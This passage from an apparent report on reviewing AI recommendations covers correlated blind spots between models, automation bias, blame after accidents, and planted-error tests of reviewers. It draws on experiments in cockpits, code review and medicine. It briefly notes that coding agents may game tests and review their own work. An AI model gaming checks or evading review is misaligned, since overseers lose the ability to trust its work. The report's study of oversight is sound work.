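In the worked example, which uses assumed numbers, a company receives 40 wrong recommendations a month, and a first check that catches 70% of them misses 12. If a second check also catches 70% and its errors are independent of the first one's, it misses 3.6 of those 12 on average. Together the two checks catch 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, the total stays at 70%.

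Similar models probably fall in between. Suppose that no model in the family recognises 8 of the 40 wrong recommendations, and that each check catches 28 of the other 32. Each check still catches 70% overall, so a company that tested them separately would notice nothing unusual. But two together catch only 79%, and adding more checks from the same family can't raise the total above 80%.

| Checks, each catching 70% (assumed numbers) | Independent errors | Shared blind spot (8 of 40) | Identical errors |
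|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two | 91% | 79% | 70% |
| Three | 97% | 80% | 70% |

Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If two checks each wrongly stop 5% of the 960 correct recommendations, and do so independently, together they stop 94, compared with 48 for one check. Adding the second check could therefore nearly double the false alarms and bring little benefit.

Similar models are likely to miss the same faults because they have learned from much the same code. Monperrus accepts that a model may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. He suggests using reviewers that specialise in security, but he doesn't measure how often the writing and reviewing models miss the same faults. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in public projects where an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

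StrongDM's held-out scenarios make it harder for the coding agent to game the test, but they don't prevent the same misunderstanding from entering both the product and the test. If an agent misreads Slack's documentation, it may build a faulty product, and another agent on the same model may build an imitation of Slack with the same fault, so the scenario passes. Willison reports that Jay Taylor, who built StrongDM's imitations, required them to work with popular client libraries for the real services. This reduced the risk because those libraries are outside code that already works with the real services. Compilers, measurements and electrical codes can also make a check more independent of the model.

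Shared blind spots also weaken the plan to send only doubtful changes to people. A model will not report uncertainty about a fault it does not recognise, so the 8 unrecognised errors in the assumed company would go through as routine unless a fixed rule sent them to a person.

Even a mediocre human reviewer can be useful there. In the assumed example with the shared blind spot, a second automated check catches 3.5 of the 12 errors that the first one missed. A person who catches only 30% of errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would catch 3.6 of the 12. That holds only if the person judges independently, because a reviewer who reads the automated review first and repeats it will miss the same errors.

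## The case for trusting human review only where it has been measured

A reviewer who catches only 30% of a model's errors may still be worth having, but a company that relies on one needs to know that the figure is 30% and not 5%. Very few companies know this. Some engineers and researchers conclude that human review shouldn't be considered a safeguard or a waste until someone has measured how many wrong recommendations the particular reviewers stop and how many right ones they delay. They point to the history of automation, in which people assigned to watch machines often did it badly and then took the blame.

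### Leaving people the checks they are least practised for

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over when it failed. But people lose skills they don't use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take over, which is usually when something unusual has gone wrong.

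Monitoring is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Plants tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can tick a box on an approval form that reads "I have checked the calculations" without having checked them.

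Bainbridge also points out that managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and more effort doesn't solve the problem. An engineer who approves a surrogate model's estimate without running the full simulation is in much the same position.

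Bainbridge's operators often had only seconds or minutes, whereas someone reviewing a pull request can run the code and ask a colleague. She concludes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her point about practice applies better to engineering review. She reported concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later operators might lack those skills. An engineer who has sized wires for ten years will probably notice 12-gauge wire on a 22-ampere circuit, but one who has only ever approved a model's wiring plans may not. A good catch rate may therefore fall once the engineers who achieved it leave.

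### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, after an accident, a person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have kept the reactor cool, and early headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators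 later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had also been looking down.

Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless, and a handful of famous accidents can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. In one of her own examples, the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s and the manufacturer was rightly blamed, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

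Her argument is a problem for supporters of sign-off, who want a signature to carry consequences. A penalty makes reviewers more careful only if care would have revealed the fault. If competent colleagues working under the same conditions miss the same kind of error nine times in ten, punishing the person who signed will not prevent the next failure. An investigator could use a measured catch rate to judge whether the signer had a fair chance of finding the error.

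### Putting the burden of proof on the institution

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that advise judges on releasing defendants before trial. Green concludes that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.

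Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight does harm when the oversight doesn't work. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, because a person has the final say. The rule reassures the public, and the agency and its supplier can blame the low-ranking official who made the final decision.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without that evidence, they should not use it. The justification would then need public review and approval. He would rule out some algorithms, such as those that violate fundamental rights, however good the oversight.

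The burden of proof has an obvious equivalent inside an engineering company, though public approval does not. The company could not count an engineer's review as protection in its safety argument until it had tested that engineer's review. Applied strictly, this rule would delay some tools that outperform unaided engineers while someone collects the evidence. A trial in which people review real recommendations that are not carried out would shorten the delay.

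### What approval logs can and cannot show

The easiest evidence to collect is what review software already records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard record of what a bank's AI agent may do and how well the bank has tested its limits. Under this scheme, a bank that has switched on an approval step can claim that people control the agent only if its logs show reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting what the agent proposes. If people approve by reflex, the agent counts as one that works alone and asks for help only when it needs it.

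| Signal | When it is informative | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approve | The approval came faster than anyone could read the item | Whether a long delay was reading or lunch |
| Edit rate | Reviewers change the substance of recommendations | Whether the unedited items needed no change |
| Rejection rate | It drops suddenly, although the model and the work are the same | Whether a steadily low rate reflects a good model or idle reviewers |
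| Share of silent approvals | It rises on busy days | Whether a reviewer who wrote nothing had read the item |

Rejection rate is the easiest of these to misread. In the worked example's notation, reviewers reject a share *wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*, and readers can't work out the model's error rate, the catch rate and the false challenge rate from that figure alone. Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that two teams each review 1,000 recommendations and wrongly challenge 1% of the correct ones. The first team's model is wrong 1% of the time, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. The second team's model is wrong 4% of the time, and its reviewers catch 25%. The first team rejects about 19 recommendations and misses one error, while the second rejects about 20 and misses 30.

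Managers who turn these signals into targets make them less useful. A reviewer who needs a higher edit rate can reword a sentence in every recommendation.

A company can also have someone recheck a sample of approved recommendations, but few of them will be wrong. In the worked example, which uses assumed rates, 12 of the 924 approved recommendations are wrong. A second reviewer who checked 100 of them and missed nothing would find one or two errors on average, and about a quarter of the time would find none.

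### Planted errors

A planted error solves this problem because the organisation knows in advance that the item is wrong. Airport security has used this method, called threat image projection, for years. While a screener looks at X-ray images of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them. If the screener reports the threat, the display shows that it was artificial and removes it, and the screener checks the real bag again. If the screener clears the bag, the display shows that they missed a threat. The airport can then measure how often screeners catch projected threats, without waiting for a real bomb.

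Hsu and colleagues propose something similar for approving agents' actions, which they call habituation testing. The bank occasionally inserts a materially wrong proposal, records whether the reviewer stops it, and blocks it before it can take effect. Hsu and colleagues don't spell out the procedure, so an engineering organisation would have to work out several details itself.

An organization that wants to test its reviewers would first need realistic errors. The best source is its own record of recommendations that reviewers rejected for good reason and changes that someone later had to undo. An engineer can put one of these faults into a correct recommendation, for example by changing the wire for the larger heat pump unit to 12-gauge. Some planted items should leave something out, such as the need for wire rated for wet locations, so that the test also covers omissions. A second engineer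 should confirm that each item is wrong and that a reviewer with the usual documents could find the error. The mix should resemble the model's real mistakes, since a set full of obvious slips would make reviewers look better than they are.

Reviewers should know that the programme exists, roughly how many planted items to expect and who will see the results, but not which items are planted. Keeping the programme secret can backfire. In 2021 a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel barred contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent the project deliberately flawed patches, without warning its reviewers, to study whether the patches would get through.

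A planted error in a wiring plan can hurt someone if it reaches an electrician. The software that merges code or issues drawings therefore needs a list of planted items, hidden from reviewers, and must block those items whatever the reviewer decides. If it can't read the list, it should release nothing. After the review, the organisers should quickly restore the correct version and delete the planted one, so that no colleague copies a figure from it and no later model trains on it as approved work.

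Hsu and colleagues want planted proposals to be benign, presumably so that little harm results if reviewers fail to block one. This is prudent, but a company most needs to know whether its reviewers catch dangerous errors. It could plant dangerous proposals in an isolated copy of the system, although reviewers who know they are working in a copy may be more careful than usual. The test should also take place on ordinary working days, because a test in a quiet week would not measure review under the usual workload. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers who work to "a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

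Feedback should follow each decision immediately and include the evidence that revealed the error. With planted errors, reviewers regularly see that careful checking finds mistakes. If the assumed company, where 37% of challenges were justified, plants 20 errors a month and its reviewers catch 14, the justified share rises to 47% (42 of 90). If the model improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the planted errors raise the justified share from about 12% to 30%.

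Planting errors may improve the catch rate it is supposed to measure, because people searching for rare targets tend to miss a larger share of them than people searching for common ones. The result applies to review while the programme is running, so a company that tests for a month and then stops should expect its reviewers to do worse afterwards.

### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, but with so few items luck plays a large part. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the limits are

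(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here they are about 48% and 85%. The reviewers may be missing half the errors or only one in seven.

For larger samples, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of items. If *p* is 70%, a margin of 10 percentage points needs about 80 items, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

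| Planted errors (assumed results) | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 80 | 56 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| 320 | 224 | 70% | 65% to 75% |

The formula assumes that each result is independent. Showing four errors to 20 people each produces 80 results, but they contain much less information than results from 80 different errors, because one unusually hard error would account for a quarter of the score.

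Small samples are a strong reason not to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches 17 of 20 planted errors has a confidence interval of about 64% to 95%, which overlaps heavily with that of a colleague who catches 14. A team can learn something useful by pooling its results, but most reviewers will never see enough planted errors for a fair personal score.

Once the company knows the catch rate, it can estimate how many real errors got through. Its reviewers made 28 justified challenges in the assumed month. If they catch 70% of errors, there were 28 / 0.7 = 40 errors, and 12 slipped past. If the 70% comes from only 20 planted items, the catch rate could be from 48% to 85%, and about 5 to 30 errors could have slipped past. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, more real errors got through than estimated.

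The assumed company also needs four months to reach 80 planted errors at 20 a month. In the example Hsu and colleagues give for a coding agent, the assurance record expires after one month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change materially. A company that updates its model every few weeks will have to plant more errors each month or accept wide intervals.

### Cost, trust and reviewers who learn the test

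Planted errors take up time that reviewers could spend on real work. If each review takes 20 minutes and each planted error takes an hour to prepare, 80 of them take about 107 hours. The company in this example spends about 333 hours a month on reviews of unknown value. The same planted errors can also test automated reviewers, and comparing the results would show which errors both people and models miss. If the test shows that people catch almost nothing, the company can spend the money elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent that acts without approval but has a tested way of stopping safely may be safer than one that relies on an unreliable human fallback.

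The cost argument is much harder to answer for rare reviews. A NASA board that examines one spacecraft will never see 80 planted errors, and a false figure in its data could mislead a whole project. Bainbridge recommends simulator practice for seldom-used skills. Similarly, board members could review old designs whose faults are already known, though this would test the members and not the actual review they will conduct.

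Bainbridge argued against one version of planting errors, artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Reviewers in a planted-error programme can still form a fair opinion of the model because they learn afterwards which errors were artificial, but they can't tell during the review, and some will become too suspicious. Suppose the programme raises the assumed catch rate from 70% to 85% but doubles the false challenge rate to 10%. Reviewers then catch 6 more errors a month and make 48 more false challenges, which is worthwhile only if approving a wrong recommendation does more than eight times as much harm as a false challenge. The company therefore has to track both rates.

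Testing reviewers with planted errors may also cause them to lose trust in their managers. If a company disciplines people for missing planted errors, its reviewers will probably hunt for those errors in particular. Hsu and colleagues say that these tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Reporting only team results would help, and is also the better choice statistically.

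Reviewers may learn to tell planted items from real ones. Odd timing, an unfamiliar author or a mistake the model never makes can reveal that an item was planted, and screeners who see the same stored images often enough may come to recognise them. Organisers can use new errors and occasionally ask reviewers to guess which items were planted. If the guesses beat chance, the reviewers' score is inflated.

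Tests with planted errors include only errors that somebody thought of, however well hidden. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. A company could begin to check by recording every real error that surfaces later and looking at how often reviewers had stopped that kind of error when it was planted.

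## Do experienced reviewers notice wrong recommendations?

A company can test its own reviewers by planting errors. Researchers have run similar experiments since the 1990s, deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Hardly any of the participants were engineers reviewing a product they knew well, so each result applies to engineering only as far as its task resembles engineering review. It matters especially whether participants had their own evidence to check the advice against and enough time to use it.

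### Simulated cockpits

In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching its gauges, which were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that announced problems and recommended responses, but it sometimes failed to announce a problem. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the unannounced problems, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Missing an unannounced problem is called an omission error, and following a wrong recommendation is called a commission error.

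In a study by Mosier and colleagues, professional airline pilots missed about 55% of the problems that the automation failed to report, despite their experience. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered signs of a fire that had not been there.

A pilot has little time and good reason to treat a possible fire as real, whereas someone reviewing a wiring plan can look up the electrical code. The false memories may matter more to engineers, because a reviewer honestly explaining why they approved something could cite evidence they never saw.

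### Developers who start from a model's review

The experiment closest to everyday engineering review tested code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to review small programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game. The developers had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and 28 of them were working professionals. The researchers had put 48 faults into 12 programs. Most were structure or documentation problems, but some were logic errors, such as a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

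Developers either worked alone, started from a review by OpenAI's GPT-4, or started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers wrote that last review and had GPT-4 reword it so it would pass as automated. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of the three conditions.

| | Worked alone | Started from GPT-4's review | Started from the perfect review |
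|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in a typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers added very few of the rest. The extra problems in the longer reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and the other problems GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6.

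The automated review also did not save time. The differences were not statistically significant, but developers took longer even with the perfect review, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

If a reviewer finds 50% of the faults alone, a model finds 42%, and the two miss faults independently, together they should find about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). A realistic figure would be lower, since some faults are hard for everybody. But the combined reviews found only 50%, no more than a reviewer alone, because the developers looked where the model pointed.

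This is strong evidence of omission errors but weak evidence of commission errors, because the researchers planted no false comments in GPT-4's reviews and many of the comments that developers kept were valid. Keeping a comment also takes a reviewer no effort. In the public projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, accepting a suggestion meant changing the code, and code authors did not adopt most of the agents' suggestions.

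The experiment is also small, and Tufano and colleagues warn that it may be statistically underpowered. Their regression estimates that GPT-4's review had almost exactly zero effect on whether developers found a planted fault, but the margin of error is wide. If developers working alone find a fault half the time, developers with GPT-4's review might find it anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the time. The programs were short and unfamiliar, so developers could not draw on the knowledge of a codebase that makes a colleague's review valuable.

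GPT-4 dates from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. If a better model found 80% of the faults, a reviewer who kept all its comments and added nothing would outperform one who worked alone. But the remaining faults would be ones the model cannot detect, and this evidence suggests the reviewer would rarely look for them.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) examines how people review code they believe a model wrote. Researchers put faults in human-written code, labelled some segments as the output of a fictional AI tool, and tracked reviewers' eyes. Reviewers gave the labelled code as much scrutiny as the rest and spent more time on it, so the label alone doesn't seem to make people careless. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, a list of places to look influenced reviewers.

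Developers can recognise bad output when their only task is to judge it. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight Ericsson developers assessed ten model-written reviews and pointed out wrong variable types, irrelevant remarks and incorrect comments. The exercise could not show which problems they missed.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most trials in which professionals receive wrong advice about their own field are in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models that give second opinions, summarises several, including one in which Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased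 model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by wrong recommendations. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. The half who received a language model's recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, while the half who received recommendations without errors averaged 85%. No group worked without the model, so the trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

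*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments, two of which compared doctors with different levels of experience. In one, radiologists graded how suspicious a mammogram looked, and in the other, physicians interpreted heart tracings.

| Readers | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
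| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Physicians outside cardiology training | 86% | 27% |
| Cardiology fellows | 85% | 42% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half the cases. Senior radiologists were less likely than juniors to accept a grade that was too high, but about as likely to make omission errors.

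Other trials report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI estimate led an expert to cross a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one, so the AI slightly reduced accuracy on the threshold question. The paper reports the 38 errors as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right, so wrong advice misled the experts in more than 7% of the cases where they received it.

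These tasks resemble judging a weld from a photograph, where an experienced inspector can examine the evidence but cannot run a test to settle the matter. In much engineering review, the reviewer can check the answer, for example by recalculating a structural load or running a program.

### Emissions tables and aircraft silhouettes

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, a task closer to checking a design summary. Each worker saw ten tables and could confirm or reject the figure for each. The researchers had chosen the errors in advance, copying the kinds that real models make.

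Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong row or year. When spotting the error required applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen, they caught only 31%. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting rule. The undersized wire in the heat pump example is this harder kind of error, because noticing it requires applying the rule.

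Workers with a favourable attitude to AI were less accurate than sceptics because they left more errors uncorrected. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, perhaps because it was too small or because lack of effort wasn't the problem.

Some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. This requirement had little or no effect on overall accuracy, depending on the analysis. Review software that requires a written reason for every rejection may have a similar effect, so a company that adds such a field should track both its catch rate and its false challenge rate.

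*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Participants had up to 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

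In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8% and 18% after adjusting for age, sex and practice scores. Cadets may have done better because of their military training, their greater familiarity with AI, or the three years between the two surveys. They also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public.

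We can learn little about design reviews from judgements of silhouettes made in a few seconds. But the cadets' sensitivity to testing suggests that people can learn to ask how well an adviser has been tested before they rely on it.

### Engineers who reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates how often they did so. The totals behind the figure are about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice, even rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their first answer in those rounds did not reject the advice.

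Better evidence comes from Nandy and colleagues' experiments on jet engine brackets, which had 90 participants, mostly engineering students. Each participant made 30 choices between two brackets, and in 21 of them one bracket was better by the researchers' ranking. The simulated model suggested the better bracket in 15 of those 21 choices (71%) and the worse bracket in the other 6.

In the first experiment, which had two objectives, the typical participant picked the better bracket 83% of the time when the suggestion was wrong (the catch rate), but only 73% of the time when it was right (a false challenge rate of 27%). In the second experiment, which had three objectives, participants were about as likely to reject right suggestions as to follow wrong ones.

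When the two brackets were equally good, participants in the first experiment followed the model's arbitrary suggestion 78% of the time, while those in the second followed it no more often than chance. So the same kind of participant can rely on a model for close calls and overrule it when its answer is better. Nandy and colleagues noticed that many participants seemed to prefer stiffness to low weight, and rejected lighter brackets that bent a little more. Some of the "errors" may therefore reflect a different idea of a good bracket, since the researchers weighted the objectives equally and many engineers would not do so for a part that holds up an engine.

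Nandy and colleagues summarise earlier design studies, which had mixed results. Drone designers produced better designs with AI help, whether or not they considered themselves experts. In a 2021 study of truss design by Zhang, Raina, Cagan and McComb, AI help appeared to hurt the teams that were already performing well. Average advice probably does more harm to a strong team than to a weak one.

In another study that Nandy and colleagues cite, engineering designers began with high confidence in an AI adviser. They lost it quickly when the adviser was right only 20% of the time, but their confidence held steady when it was right 80% of the time.

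### Whether a person and a model together beat the better of the two

The broadest summary of experiments on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.23. The combination usually improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

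The worked example, with its assumed numbers, shows how this happens: the reviewers made more wrong calls in total than someone who approved everything unread. In the report's earlier notation, review raises the share of right calls only if *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*f*. That condition is the same as

*w* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

With the assumed catch rate of 70% and false challenge rate of 5%, review improves accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. The rates from the first bracket experiment raise that threshold to about 25%. The simulated model was wrong 29% of the time, and participants improved on it slightly, choosing correctly 76% of the time compared with its 71%. If the model had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have made more correct choices by always following its recommendations.

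The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against engineering review than it first appears, because most of its experiments count rejecting a good answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. In engineering, the two mistakes rarely do equal harm, so a review that makes more mistakes in total can still be worthwhile, as in the worked example.

The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined date from 2020 to 2023, but later trials with language models have shown a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians using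 AI also did better than those using conventional resources, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone. In dermatology, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both of the effects named in its title.

Based on these results, a programme leader could reasonably remove the reviewer wherever the model is more accurate, provided that the model's errors do little harm and someone has measured its accuracy on the same kind of work. If either condition fails, the average over 106 experiments isn't enough to decide whether to remove the reviewer.

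### What expertise changes

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, especially when it gives them a way to check it. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and physicians in which those with specific training in wound care, and those who diagnosed better before seeing the AI's advice, were less likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The same explanation fits the workers Beck and colleagues studied, who mostly failed where they had to apply a rule.

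Seniority is a poorer guide to whether a reviewer will notice a wrong recommendation. Romeo and Conti also describe an experiment in which 150 senior executives made decisions about research investment. AI advice improved their decisions but also led them to overestimate the AI's reliability. This is one of the few results about people who resemble programme leaders. In another of the reviewed studies, radiologists rated AI advice as worse than human advice but relied on it anyway, so a reviewer who says they distrust the model may still follow it.

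Expertise can also make people too dismissive of an algorithm's advice. Nandy and colleagues cite forecasting experiments in which experts were less accurate than non-experts because they discounted this advice. An organisation that assigns only its most senior engineers to review a good model's recommendations may catch more errors but still make worse decisions overall.

### What accountability changes

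Experiments only partly support the claim that people check more carefully when they have to sign off by name. In the study of airline pilots, telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their handling of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers did not control who felt accountable, so careful pilots may just be more likely to report feeling that way.

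Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. But in a later experiment on hiring decisions, which Romeo and Conti summarise, emphasising people's responsibility did not make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly.

Participants in these experiments did not risk a licence or a job, so the results cannot show what effect an engineer's seal has. They do suggest that it matters what reviewers are accountable for. A reviewer who is accountable for clearing the queue has little reason to behave like the students who were accountable for accuracy.

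### What a realistic task changes

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to be careful. Of the studies they surveyed, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for work such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. In two more, participants with relevant expertise did work unlike their own. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own field found much weaker bias. All four studies that did not find the bias also used experts on their own kind of task.

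The pattern is encouraging for engineering review, but it rests on few studies, and the subtotals for the nine studies add up to ten. In the mammogram experiment, however, even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy, although grading mammograms is their ordinary work. Evidently, reviewers can still be misled on a familiar task if they have no independent way to test the advice, or if they see it before forming a view.

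Most experiments are also unrealistic because wrong advice is very common in them, which probably makes reviewers look better than they are. The model was wrong in half of the Pakistani physicians' cases and in four of the last seven tables that Beck and colleagues' workers saw, whereas in the assumed company it is wrong 4% of the time. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

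A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) had a more realistic error rate. Pathologists assessed lung tissue with and without a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The model's developers, who ran the trial, report that pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. If all 12 came from the 120 wrong predictions, as the description implies, this happened in 10% of the observations where the model was wrong. The share of the model's errors that pathologists accepted could be higher, because the 12 exclude cases they would have misjudged without the model.

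## What happens to review when the volume grows

Those experiments gave people a fixed set of cases, but engineers get new work to review every day, and coding agents can produce it faster than anyone can read it. People review less well late in a long session, when faults are rare, and after approving many similar items. A busy team using a good model works under all three conditions.

### Long sessions

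In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock face with a single pointer that moved one step every second and report when it occasionally jumped two steps. In his 1948 results, volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and roughly a quarter after that. Those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse. Bainbridge drew on this research when she doubted that operators could monitor a quiet plant.

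Reading a pull request is less monotonous, and reviewers can take a break. The nearest evidence from software comes from Enrico Fregnan and colleagues, who in 2022 asked 106 participants to review a change with two planted defects in different files. Some participants saw the two files in swapped positions. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. Participants may have been tired by then, or they may have read the first file more carefully. Either way, reviewers read more of the code less closely when a change is longer.

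Approving a long run of wiring plans is closer to Mackworth's task, because each plan looks like the last and almost none needs a response.

### Rare faults

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task designed to resemble airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target.

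Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer.

These are searches through pictures, and checking a calculation is a different skill. But a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 recommendations has the same reason to stop early. The worked example has so far kept the catch rate at 70% even when the model improves. Suppose instead that the share of wrong recommendations falls from 4% to 1%, and the catch rate drops to 40% because errors have become rare. Reviewers then miss 6 errors in 1,000 recommendations, down from 12, so the company still gains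 from the better model. But if the better model also brings 3,100 recommendations a month, reviewers miss about 19 errors, and the company is worse off than when it started. All of these numbers are assumed.

### Approvals that become habit

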